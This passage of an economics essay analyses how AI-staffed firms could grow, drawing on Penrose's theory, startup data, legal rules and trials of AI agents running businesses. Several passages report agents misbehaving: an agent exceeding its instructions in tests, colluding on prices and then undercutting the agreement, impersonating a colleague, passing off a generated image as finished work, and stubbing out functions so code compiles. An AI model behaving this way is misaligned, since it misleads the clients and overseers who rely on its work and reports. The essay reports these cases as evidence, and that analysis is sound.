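Ide and Talamàs's model can't show how quickly AI-staffed firms would grow, because it has no hiring costs and assumes that everyone's knowledge is easy to observe. The economist Edith Penrose's older theory is more useful here. In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), she argued that a firm's experienced managers limit how fast it can expand. New managers become fully useful only after they have worked with the existing team, which can absorb a limited number at a time. Once they have settled in, they can help absorb the next group. Penrose's limit applies to a firm's growth rate rather than to its size, as Lucas's does.

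Suppose a firm's staff spend 10% of their time on hiring, and each recruit takes up a quarter of a staff-year (one person's work for a year). That is 13 weeks, which is within the Swiss range. The firm can then grow by 0.10/0.25, or 40%, a year. Going from 10 workers to 1,000 takes

ln(100) / ln(1.4) ≈ 13.7 years

If adding an AI agent takes only a hundredth of a staff-year, or about two and a half working days, each worker can add ten a year. The workforce then grows elevenfold every year and reaches 1,000 in ln(100)/ln(11) ≈ 1.9 years.

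If each person can supervise only 20 agents, however, a workforce of 1,000 must include about 48 people (1,000/21). The firm still recruits them in the ordinary way, which takes about 4.6 years. The table gives the result for other spans of control.

| Agents per person | People in a workforce of 1,000 | Years to grow from 10 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 13.7 |
| 5 | 167 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 91 | 6.6 |
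| 20 | 48 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 20 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 1.9 |

Being able to supervise more agents makes a big difference up to about 50 per person. Beyond that, the time it takes to set up agents becomes the tighter limit.

The shorter times also assume that agents can set up other agents. If only the original ten people could do this, they would add 100 agents a year, and the firm would need almost ten years instead of two. With a span of 20, having people do all the setup would add roughly two years to the 4.6 years. Agents can therefore remove most of Penrose's limit only if they can also bring in newcomers.

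The figure of 13.7 years is very rough. It would be about 9 with the German cost of eight weeks, and more than 23 if every recruit cost 24 weeks. If a tenth of the staff left every year, the firm would grow by only 30% a year and need between 17 and 18 years. But the example counts the whole cost of hiring as time taken from existing staff, and part of that cost is the newcomer's own low output. If only half fell on existing staff, the firm would need about 8 years. The firm could also grow faster by spending more than 10% of its time on hiring. AI staff would still speed up growth under all these assumptions, but the difference could be much smaller than in the table.

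### What would limit growth instead

Once hiring is easy, a firm's growth depends on other things, and better AI would help with only some of them. It would help most with supervision and checking, if it made fewer mistakes and was better at noticing them.

It is harder to predict how scarce computing power will be. A better model may need less of it for a given job, but firms would also want to run many more agents. In Ide and Talamàs's model, the rent for an agent rises to the full value of what it could produce by itself. If computing power were that scarce, firms could add agents quickly but not cheaply. Growing firms also need capital, because they often have to pay for computing power before their clients pay them. Better AI would reduce this need if it brought down the cost of each job.

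A firm that grows from 10 workers to 1,000 needs roughly a hundred times as many customers, or much larger ones. Ide and Talamàs leave this problem out by assuming there is always more work available than people and AI together can do. Better AI could help the accounting firm offer lower prices and faster service. But clients may want to see a few years of accurate returns before they trust it with their taxes, and making more copies of the AI would not shorten that wait.

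Better AI wouldn't remove licensing rules either. If the law allows AI only to advise a licensed accountant, the firm needs more accountants as it grows. Ide and Talamàs find that total output is lower when AI can only give advice than when it can also work on its own. But the least knowledgeable workers benefit more from AI that only advises, because it helps them without competing for their jobs. Some people would therefore have a good reason to defend such rules even if AI became very reliable.

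### The case for fully automated firms

Patel argues for going further in his January 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, *What fully automated firms will look like*. He imagines companies whose workers and managers are all AIs that can do basically anything a human can. He calls the essay loose speculation and says he is 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms would work.

Patel thinks people focus too much on how clever each AI will be and too little on the advantages of copying it. A company could copy its best engineer, or a whole team that works well together, and set the copies to work on a thousand projects. It could also copy its chief executive. Google's chief executive can't read every customer complaint or review every code change, but Patel imagines copies of an AI chief executive replacing all of the company's 30,000 middle managers. Each copy would report back in full, so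 the central AI would know far more about the company than any human manager could. Copying would remove Penrose's limit, since experienced managers would be as easy to copy as anyone else. It would also greatly weaken Lucas's limit, because a manager's attention would grow with the available computing power.

Patel also thinks good firms would spread faster if they were automated. In Clearer Thinking's *Human evolution and AI evolution (with Dwarkesh Patel)* (2024), a podcast interview, he said that successful companies can't reproduce themselves now because their culture decays and their best people leave. An automated firm could copy whatever made it successful and try it in another industry. Large firms might benefit most, because they could spread the cost of training a model in their own methods over more workers. If the training costs $100 million, a firm that runs a million copies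 spends $100 per worker, while one that runs a thousand spends $100,000. Patel notes that small firms could avoid this disadvantage by renting a model whose maker spreads the training cost over many customers.

Competitors can copy agents too. Chatterji and colleagues argue that any company one founder could build with AI staff would soon face rivals built the same way. Patel expects firms' advantage to come from data and intellectual property that others can't get, such as Tesla's records of millions of hours of driving. Easy copying could therefore make AI spread quickly even if early adopters earned little from it.

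Unwritten knowledge is a more serious difficulty. Much of the accounting firm's knowledge is in the heads of its staff and clients, and a firm with no people could learn it only from the clients. Patel's scenario assumes AI that can learn on the job, so this objection applies mainly to building such firms with today's models. But he also told Clearer Thinking that even after human-level AI arrived, it would probably take at least many years to work out how to run a very efficient AI firm. People needed thousands of years to learn to manage large organisations, and he expects many of the first AI firms to fail. That delay would be slow diffusion in the ordinary sense, because the AI could already do the work.

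Patel's view of accountability is less convincing. A principal-agent problem arises when people who act for someone else pursue their own interests instead. Patel says there would be no such problem inside an automated firm, because all the copies would work for its profits. But copies of one model can all share a goal that differs from the owners'. If a firm's whole staff tended to exceed their instructions, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in tests, no colleague would be likely to report it. Patel does expect a worse principal-agent problem between the AI management and the shareholders, who would know no more about the business than they do now. The shareholders could hire people to watch the AI, but the firm would then need human supervisors again.

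Somebody also has to take responsibility for errors. A client whose tax return is wrong can sue an accounting firm even if the firm has no employees. But if the same mistake affects every client, the claims could exceed what the firm is worth, so clients and insurers may insist that a qualified person check the work. More reliable AI would make such claims rarer but wouldn't settle who should pay them.

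## Evidence on new firms as a route for new technology

AI can spread when existing firms convert to it and when new firms built around it take customers from them. How much AI-staffed firms could speed up this spread depends on how quickly they can win customers while existing firms are also converting.

### What entry adds to conversion

Suppose that each year incumbents convert a share c of the output that still relies on old methods, and entrants capture a share n of it. If both rates stay constant and apply continuously, then

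share switched after t years = 1 − e^(−(c + n)t)

and half of output has switched after ln 2 / (c + n) years. The table keeps incumbents at 5% a year and varies the entrants' rate.

| Share entrants capture each year | Years until half of output has switched | Entrants' part of the switched output |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.9 | 0% |
| 2% | 9.9 | 29% |
| 5% | 6.9 | 50% |
| 10% | 4.6 | 67% |
| 20% | 2.8 | 80% |

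The shorter times are optimistic, because entrants start small. If they begin with 0.1% of the market and double in size every year, they need 6.6 years to reach 10%. By then, incumbents converting at 5% a year would have switched more than a quarter of output. AI staff might help most in these early years, when a firm that doesn't have to recruit could grow much faster than an ordinary one.

The two rates also affect each other. An accounting firm that loses clients to an AI-staffed rival has a strong reason to buy agents itself, so entry can speed up conversion. But the clients who leave first may be those who like AI most, and the firm might soon have converted their work anyway. Adding the two rates would then overstate what the entrants contribute.

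### New shops and new factories

American retail provides the clearest historical example of new firms changing an industry. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006), in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, studied individual shops during the 1990s, a decade of rapid technological change in retail. Virtually all of the sector's growth in labour productivity came from new shops displacing much less productive ones that closed, and almost none came from shops that stayed open.

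Much of this turnover, however, took place inside existing companies, as chains opened new shops and closed old ones. Retail is therefore also a case where incumbents led, by building new units instead of converting old ones. An accounting company could do the same with AI by opening an AI-staffed branch under its own name and gradually moving clients to it, without reorganising its old offices. The branch would have the company's licences and reputation from the first day, which an independent entrant would need years to acquire.

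Incumbents can also lead by conversion, as AT&T did when it replaced its own switchboards over almost sixty years.

New factories were important in the spread of electricity, but it still spread slowly. *Modeling the Transition to a New Economy* (Atkeson and Kehoe, 2006) explains this with a model in which a factory keeps the basic design it opened with, and only a new factory can use the latest one. Every factory also becomes more productive with experience, which its owner loses by closing it. Suppose a steam-powered factory started at a productivity of 100 and has reached 150 after many years, while a new electric factory would start at 120. The owner will probably keep the old factory open until new ones would start at a much higher productivity.

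Atkeson and Kehoe used records of how American factories opened, grew and closed to estimate that this learning continues for at least 20 years. With that estimate, the model reproduces the slow spread of electric power quite well, although they did not choose its parameters to fit that history. It also explains why manufacturers kept investing in steam, which rose from about 50% of factory power in 1869 to about 80% in 1899.

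This result counts against the idea that easier hiring would make entry fast. In the model, a new factory can already hire as many workers as it wants at the going wage, but the transition still takes decades because old factories have experience that new ones lack.

The main weakness is that Atkeson and Kehoe infer learning from how much factories grow as they age. A factory might also grow because more customers have heard of it. An older method, which measures productivity directly, shows very little learning, which would imply a fast transition. Atkeson and Kehoe argue that this method would show no learning in their model even when there was a lot, but the disagreement makes the figure of 20 years uncertain.

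They argue that a transition is slow only if people have built up a great deal of knowledge about the old technology. For the shift to information technology to take as long as the shift to electricity, over half of the workforce would have had to work in organisations whose business practices were more than sixty years old. Few accounting firms have worked the same way for sixty years, which is a reason to expect AI entrants to face weaker resistance than electric factories did. An entrant whose agents could learn on the job and share what they learned might also match established firms' experience within months.

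### Registrations and employers

Americans are registering businesses at a record rate. Business Report's *America's startup boom is real, but it's not creating as many jobs* counts 3.23 million applications in the first half of 2026, 12.1% more than a year earlier. Barber (2026), in *Small business creation is booming. What's contributing to the rise?*, puts the total at about 3.1 million, also from census data.

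These are applications for a tax number, and many of them never lead to a business with staff. The Census Bureau therefore projects how many applicants will start paying employees within four quarters. The September figures below come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026), and the October figures come from Nordqvist's *US business applications fell faster than projected employer startups* (2026).

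| Period in 2026 | Applications | Projected employers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | 3.23 million | 184,000 | 5.7% |
| September | 534,947 | 29,022 | 5.4% |
| October | 501,609 | 27,867 | 5.6% |

The share has averaged 10.2% since 2005, according to the consumer website Finder. Registrations have grown much more than the number of new employers. FRED's *Projected Business Formations Within Four Quarters* (2026) shows that the projection for July 2004 was already 22,694, although that figure is not seasonally adjusted and the October figure is.

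The boom may also be fading. The October total is less than 1% above the October 2025 figure of 498,416 in FRED's *Business Applications* (2026), which predates the Bureau's latest revision.

For ordinary firms, a low share of employers would suggest that most applicants have a hobby or a side job. For AI-staffed firms the share is ambiguous, because a company that replaced a hundred bookkeepers with agents might have no payroll either. Business Report notes that applications with a planned date for paying wages fell by 18.6%, even though the number of projected employers rose by 14.9%. This could mean that founders are using AI to put off their first hire, or that people are registering businesses because they can't find a job, as one shop owner told Barber she had done.

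The projections assume that applicants behave much as earlier ones did. The U.S. Census Bureau's (2026) release for April 2026 included records of actual new employers only up to the end of 2023. If AI has changed how many applicants go on to hire, the projections may not yet reflect it. Neither series includes sales, which would be a better test than payroll of whether new firms are taking work from old ones.

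### Whether AI is causing more firms to start

*Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) compares industries before and after generative AI became widely available in late 2022, to separate AI's effect from that of the job market and other causes. It rates each industry by how often people used the chatbot Claude for the kinds of tasks its workers do. The number of new firms rose by over 20% more in industries rated above the median than in those below it. Monthly business applications, which the paper could study only for broad sectors, rose by 3.8% more.

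The timing supports a causal effect, since the two groups of sectors had followed similar trends before late 2022. But Bena and colleagues measured exposure from conversations in December 2024, when many of the new firms already existed. If founders of software companies used Claude heavily, their own use would have made the software industry look more exposed. The ranking is fairly similar to those from two other measures of exposure, which makes this less worrying. A comparison between industries also can't show how much entry rose in total, because some founders may have started a software company instead of a restaurant.

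*Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a similar study of high-growth start-ups, estimates a smaller effect, with 6% more start-ups forming in markets more exposed to AI. *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) examines company registrations in China and attributes 6.0% of all new firms to AI. All of that increase came from small firms, and the number of large new firms fell. The effect was strongest among first-time founders and in businesses that needed little outside money.

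Three datasets suggest that AI leads more people to start firms, though the increase is probably smaller than the headline 20%. They don't show that these firms will take much business from established firms. Chen, who discussed the Chinese study at a conference, asked for evidence on survival, sales and funding, and wondered whether founders were simply rushing to pick "low-hanging fruits".

### How far start-ups are from AI-staffed firms

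The start-ups in Gupta and colleagues' data averaged about 11 employees and $686,000 in annual sales, or roughly $62,000 per employee. Many depended on investors, because average pay was about $120,000. These firms opened between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so the researchers can see how existing start-ups changed when it arrived.

A start-up whose tasks were all exposed to AI would have cut its staff by 8%. The average start-up had an exposure of 31%, which implies a cut of about 2.5%. Exposed firms were also 20% more likely to reach the top quarter for sales per employee. AI was evidently making small teams somewhat more productive, but this is far from a firm in which agents do most of the work. Gupta and colleagues mention that technology executives have made bets about a billion-dollar company with one employee, but the typical start-up so far is not close to that.

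Newer firms have changed more. Bena and colleagues estimate that start-ups in exposed industries now begin with 25% fewer employees, but that total employment in very young firms in those industries rose by 7% because there are more such firms. These estimates don't fit together exactly. If there were 20% more firms, each with 25% fewer staff, employment would fall by 10% (1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9). The figures come from different datasets, and the staffing data cover mainly technology start-ups, so the fall in size is probably smaller among ordinary new firms. New firms are still hiring people, often in the occupations most exposed to AI.

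Many of the new firms also sell AI instead of using it to compete with older firms. Among start-ups founded in 2023 or later that Bena and colleagues could classify, 42.8% had products that depended on generative AI. A firm that sells bookkeeping agents to accountants helps incumbents adopt AI, while one that uses the same agents to keep clients' books competes with them. Counting both as entrants would overstate how many new firms are competing with incumbents.

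Nearly 95% of the start-ups selling AI products relied on other companies' models to a meaningful or high degree, and only 1.3% built models or other basic infrastructure. Renting models makes entry cheap, but established competitors can usually rent the same ones.

Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI. In information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% of very large firms used it last winter, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms are also more likely to use it, so adoption rises with size but falls with age. However, 57% of the businesses that used AI did so in three or fewer functions. Most incumbents have not rebuilt themselves around AI, which leaves room for new firms that are built around it.

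### Who may own and run a company

An AI system is not a person under American law, so it can't own property, sign a contract in its own name or be sued. A company can do all three, and a single human owner can set one up. The owner could then let AI agents make nearly every decision.

Delaware, where many large American companies register, requires a corporation's directors to be human, and British companies need at least one human director. Limited liability companies (LLCs) have looser rules, because their owners can largely decide how to run the business.

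In 2014, the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that this flexibility could give an AI system many of the powers of a legal person. Someone would form an LLC, write an agreement that binds the company to follow the AI's decisions, and then resign as its only member. The company would still own its assets and be able to sign contracts. Under a model law that several states have used, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern argued that the agreement could override this rule.

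The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied in 2018 that Bayern had misread the statutes and that they don't allow a company to continue permanently without members. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thought such companies were possible and was alarmed by them, because criminals could use them and there would be nobody to punish. He doubted that states would stop them, since states compete for registration fees. Courts don't appear to have settled the question, so a bank or customer would take a considerable risk by dealing with such a company.

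Several states have since moved to deny AI legal personhood. Idaho ruled it out in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, would also bar AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Even under that bill, a person could hold those positions and leave most of the work to AI agents.

The argument over companies without members therefore matters less for the speed of diffusion than it might seem. A company with one human owner and a thousand agents could take as many customers as a company with no human owner. Banning AI from certain kinds of work, or requiring people to check its work, would slow entrants much more than requiring a human owner would.

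### What else an AI-founded company would need

A company again needs a human when it applies for a tax number, because the American tax authority asks for the name of an individual responsible for it. Banks also have to identify a person who controls a company before they open its first account. These steps take an honest founder days or weeks. They would be a much bigger obstacle for an AI system trying to start a company by itself, because it would have to find somebody willing to put their name to the company.

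Licensing rules can delay new firms' entry into a market. Almost anyone in the United States can offer bookkeeping, but most states require licensed accountants to own the majority of a firm that audits accounts. An AI-staffed entrant could therefore take over a small business's bookkeeping long before it could audit a large business.

Liability and customers' trust can limit any AI-staffed firm, but they would be harder problems for a new one. A company that rents its agents may own little that clients could claim after a costly mistake, so clients may ask the owner for a personal guarantee. An insurer with no past claims to go by could charge a lot.

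Finance seems to be becoming less of an obstacle for small software firms. Gupta and colleagues found that venture capital investors active in exposed markets made 7% more investments, but their average first investment was 12% smaller. Bena and colleagues found more entry in places with little venture capital. This helps a founder who needs to rent computing power, but not one who needs to build a warehouse or a hospital. Better AI could design those buildings and handle the paperwork, but the entrant would still have to pay for them and wait for builders to finish.

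### Where entry could be fast

The table gives a judgement of how quickly entrants staffed by AI could take customers if the AI itself were good enough.

| Industry | What would hold entrants back | Likely speed of entry |
|---|---|---|
| Software and online services | Winning users, and incumbents renting the same AI | Fast, perhaps within a few years |
| Bookkeeping and simple tax returns | Clients who rarely change accountants, and liability for errors | Moderate |
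| Audit and legal services | Rules on who may own the firm and sign its work | Slow unless the rules change |
| Hospitals | Buildings, licensed staff and, in many states, permission to open | Very slow |
| Electricity and water supply | Expensive networks, and usually one supplier per area | Almost none |
| Government | No competing supplier, except for contracted work | Almost none |

New firms are most likely to enter quickly in software, because it is highly exposed to AI, needs few physical assets and can reach customers anywhere. Information technology already accounts for 36.8% of the start-ups in Gupta and colleagues' sample. But Demirer and colleagues' data on new apps showed that more software products don't necessarily mean more customers.

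In hospitals, utilities and government, AI will have to spread mainly through the conversion of existing organizations. A new firm could still sell them billing or scheduling services, but the speed of adoption would be limited by how quickly the hospital or ministry decided to buy.

Fast entry in a few industries therefore speeds the switch across the whole economy less than the first table suggests. Suppose entrants capture 20% a year in industries that produce a tenth of all output and nothing elsewhere, while incumbents convert 5% a year everywhere. Half of all output would switch in about 12 years, compared with 13.9 years without entry. If the industries with fast entry produced 30% of output, it would take about 8.3 years.

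## Trials of AI agents doing the work of a firm

Researchers and AI companies have begun to let AI agents run businesses, or do work that businesses would otherwise pay people to do. Their trials range from simulated vending machines to a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease. The trials show how agents fail and how quickly they are improving, but none had an AI-staffed firm compete with an ordinary one for the same customers.

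### Simulated businesses and offices

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an AI agent a simulated vending machine and $500. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and pay a small daily fee, while a second agent handled simulated physical tasks such as restocking. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried the same task.

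Some of its runs went very badly. In the shortest, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent acted as though its orders had arrived while they were still on their way, so its instructions to restock the machine failed. It then searched for a support team that didn't exist and sent emails announcing that the business had closed and complaining about fees it still had to pay. A person would probably have waited a day and checked again. The worst runs matter at least as much as the average to a firm that wants to run hundreds of agents with little supervision.

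A newer version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. According to Epoch AI, the score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs, which created the test, estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000.

*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) described a trial in which three models ran competing simulated vending machines. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. This was about 18% of Andon Labs' estimate, though competition presumably lowers what any one machine can earn. The models could email one another, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. Real companies that agree on minimum prices can face fines and lawsuits.

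*AutoVend* (2026) tests agents on a network of vending machines, where every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five agents did worse than a program that manages stock by fixed rules. Agents may be competing with cheap ordinary software as well as with people, and in a routine business the software can still perform better.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, simulated an office instead of a shop. Agents worked through 175 tasks at an invented software company, using its internal websites and messaging simulated colleagues. The best agent completed 24% of the tasks at first and 30% in a 2025 update. When one agent couldn't find the right colleague in the chat program, it gave another user that colleague's name. The scores are too old to describe current agents, but a company would still want to know whether an agent cheats like this when it gets stuck.

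### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers were paid to do, including floor plans, animated advertisements, product designs and data analysis (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, at a median cost of $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633 (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). An agent receives the client's brief and files and works alone. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

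When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent did acceptable work on 6 projects (2.5%). By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 did acceptable work on about 38 (15.8%), ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 (8.3%) and GPT-5.5 (6.3%), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

Some of this progress comes from a better set-up. The first agents could spend at most $30 per project. The newer ones could spend $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised each draft. A real firm would use such aids too, so the higher result is more useful, but the models alone may not have become six times better.

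Earlier agents failed most often because their work looked amateurish (46% of failures) or was incomplete (36%). About 18% of failures involved empty, corrupt or wrongly formatted files, and some projects failed in several ways. In a more worrying case, a client asked GPT-5.5 for a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The 3D model was crude, so the agent used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work.

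Checking for such faults is difficult to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match human decisions about earlier models' work. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, two to three times as much as people did. If a design studio used this judge to decide which of Opus 4.8's projects to send to clients, at least 56% of the projects sent would be unacceptable, even if the judge accepted all the good work. For GPT-5.5, the figure would be at least 65%.

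The studio would therefore still need people to inspect everything. Giving agents only the short jobs wouldn't solve this, because they were no more likely to succeed on projects that took people less time. If every project used Fable 5's full $150 limit, each acceptable one would cost about $950, more than the average professional charged. Most projects didn't reach the limit, so the actual cost of running the agent was lower, but the $950 also leaves out the inspectors' wages.

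Even a score near 100% wouldn't show that agents could run the studio. The index excludes projects that need direct contact with clients, physical labour or a long wait before anyone can judge the result. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. Before the agent starts, somebody has already found the client, agreed what to make and written it down.

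### Shops with AI managers

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and called the agent Claudius. It chose the products, set prices and answered customers' messages. The Decoder reports that Andon Labs' staff handled the goods. Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual foods but lost money overall. Employees talked it into giving discounts and selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius" to run a vending business.

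The second phase used newer Claude models, gave the agent software for tracking customers, and added machines in New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, according to Anthropic. But The Decoder notes that people could still manipulate the agent and that it made legal errors, such as being ready to sign a contract for the future delivery of onions, a trade that American law has banned since 1958.

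The cause of the improvement is unclear, because Anthropic changed the models, the tools and the agent's instructions together and kept adjusting them throughout. A small shop that needs AI engineers to keep improving it may be much less profitable than its margin on snacks suggests. The shop's customers worked at an AI company, so they were probably more eager than most people to buy from an AI and to trick it.

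Andon Market, which Andon Labs opened in San Francisco in April 2026, is a harder test because it sells to the public. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the founders gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna decides what to sell, sets prices and deals with suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and restock shelves.

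The agent soon made mistakes with employees' schedules and ordered large amounts of unnecessary stock, including surplus candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. They said in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* that they had opened the shop mainly to learn how AI models behave. They may therefore tolerate losses that would make an ordinary owner step in. A second agent, Mona, has brought in sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor, according to Distill Intelligence, a website that collects news about AI companies. It is hard to judge Mona's profit from sales without knowing the costs.

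In these shops, an agent manages people who do the work it can't, whereas in the accounting firm, agents do the work and people supervise them. When an Andon Labs café needed a barista, its lead agent advertised the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026). That might make hiring cheaper, but the café still had to find and train a person before it could serve more coffee. Search accounts for only about a fifth of hiring costs in the Swiss figures, so an AI recruiter would ease the hiring constraint much less than AI staff would.

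### One engineer and 64 agents

Software provides a better example of agents doing the work themselves. Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out some common memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that agents using an early version of Claude Fable 5 translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days in May 2026.

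Sumner ran about 50 workflows. Most were loops in which one copy of Claude wrote code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. Up to 64 copies worked at once. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who already knew the code would have needed about a year to do the same work.

This work was unusually easy to check. The old program defined the correct behaviour, and Bun already had a test suite that made over a million checks. The tests were written in a third language, so Sumner could run the same ones on the old and new versions. Rust's compiler also listed about 16,000 errors, which he divided among the agents. An accounting firm could similarly test an agent on last year's tax returns, but it has no completed returns to check this year's against, and it gets no error message when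 a client leaves out a receipt.

The agents still needed an expert to supervise them. At first they disrupted one another's work in the shared code. Later, when Sumner asked them to make the code compile, they replaced some faulty functions with empty stand-ins. He usually dealt with such problems by changing every agent's instructions instead of correcting the code himself. This let one person supervise far more agents than he could have by reading all their work, but he had to know Bun well enough to see what was going wrong.

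The tests and reviewers missed 19 known new faults, all of which the team later fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. The reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code, so they may have been prone to the same mistakes, although a human team might also have missed these faults.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, provides some outside confirmation that the new version works in practice. He found the names of 563 Rust files inside a released version of Claude Code, which runs on Bun. Kelley (2026), *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, criticizes Sumner's approach to engineering, but Kelley created Zig and has an obvious interest in its reputation.

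A single success that its author chose to publish is weak evidence about what agents can usually do. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude. He planned to try the idea for a week and did not expect it to work. If it had failed, few people would have heard about it, and we don't know how many similar projects other engineers abandoned. The comparison with three engineers is also his own estimate, and he says the team would never have done the rewrite by hand. So the agents did extra work for an existing company, rather than work its staff would otherwise have done.

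Bun also had millions of monthly downloads before the rewrite, so Sumner's agents did not have to find out whether anyone wanted the product or work out how to reach customers. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) distinguishes between using AI to improve an activity that already has customers and quality standards, and using it to create a new product. In the second case, coding may become cheaper at once, but the founder still has to test demand and reach customers.

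### Experiments with founders

Economists have run more rigorous, randomized trials of AI's effect on small firms. In 2023, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the rest a written business guide. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports no average effect on sales and profits. With the AI adviser, owners who had been doing well did about 15% better, but those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse, possibly because the struggling owners asked for help with harder problems. Models have improved a lot since then, but owners still have to judge which advice suits their business.

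A newer experiment with 515 start-ups, *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), had much more encouraging results. All the start-ups took part in a three-month programme at the business school INSEAD, according to Infinity Compliance's *Startups that solved AI mapping problem generated 1.9x higher revenue, study finds*. Half of them also learned how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. This was meant to encourage founders to use AI for more than emails and chatbots, and to rethink their products and business models.

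The start-ups that received these examples found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They also needed about 40% less outside capital, with no clear change in their demand for workers.

This experiment is among the best evidence that diffusion can be slow even when the AI is good enough. Both groups could use the same models, so a lack of capability can't explain why one group used them more. But the experiment didn't test giving start-ups better models instead of examples, so we can't tell which would have helped more. Better AI might also have reduced the need for examples by finding its own uses in each company, as Byrnes expects AGI to do.

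I would not expect similar advice to nearly double revenue in most firms. Start-ups often earn very little at first, so a few very successful ones can raise the average a lot. Firms that join such a programme are also small and eager to change, whereas a forty-person accounting firm would have to change its habits, fee structures and arrangements with clients.

The experiment is weaker evidence about hiring. The start-ups grew without wanting more staff, as we would expect if AI reduced the need to recruit. But people still ran these firms and did much of the work, and a start-up with few customers may not have been short of workers even without AI.

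### A direct test of AI-staffed firms

The table compares what each trial can tell us about firms staffed by AI.

| Trial | Customers | Comparison | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | Simulated | Other models, and one person in the original version | Nothing during the run |
| TheAgentCompany | None, only simulated colleagues | Other models | Nothing during the task |
| Remote Labor Index | Real briefs, but no contact with clients | A professional's finished work | Judged the results |
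| Project Vend and Andon Market | Real | None | Physical work and, at Andon Market, serving customers |
| Bun | Existing users | Sumner's estimate for three engineers | One engineer directed the agents |
| Kenyan businesses and INSEAD start-ups | Real | Similar firms, chosen at random | Ran the business, with AI as an aid |

Researchers can repeat a simulation many times, but simulations leave out the risk that unhappy customers will sue or warn their friends. Andon Market has real customers and is subject to employment law, but if it fails, nobody will know whether a human manager would have done better with the same lease. The experiments with founders have proper control groups, but in them AI helped the founders rather than replacing their staff.

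A large accounting company could run a direct test by opening 128 small bookkeeping offices and staffing a random half of them with AI agents. The AI-staffed offices might be allowed one accountant for every 20 agents. The others would hire as many bookkeepers as they wanted, who could use the same AI. Every office would have the same budget and charge the same prices.

After six months, the company would send each office three times as many clients. Hiring limits how fast a firm can grow, so without this sudden increase the trial would mostly show whether agents are cheaper than bookkeepers. Outside accountants would check samples of the work without knowing which kind of office produced them, and the company would record how long each office took to serve all its clients at an acceptable error rate. The costs would have to include computing, supervision and compensation for mistakes.

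The number of offices needed depends on how large a difference the company wants to detect. A common rule of thumb for each group is

n ≈ 16 × (σ / d)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and d is the difference between the groups. If the outcome is the logarithm of how much work an office completes, with σ at 0.8, then 64 offices per group would usually be enough to detect a difference of 0.4, or about 50% more work. Detecting a 10% difference would take over 1,100 per group. One shop, however carefully its owners watch it, can't settle the question.

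If the AI-staffed offices took on the new clients in weeks, the others spent months recruiting, and error rates were similar, that would be strong evidence that AI staff remove an important limit on growth. If the AI-staffed offices were also delayed because they couldn't find enough accountants to check the agents' work, supervision would be the limit instead. If the ordinary offices kept up by giving their existing bookkeepers AI tools, firms might get most of the benefit without replacing anyone.

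This trial would not show whether an AI-staffed firm could win clients, because the company assigns them. A second stage could test this by letting clients choose between the two kinds of office, knowing which was which. It would have to last at least two tax seasons, since some clients would leave only after finding a mistake in their return.
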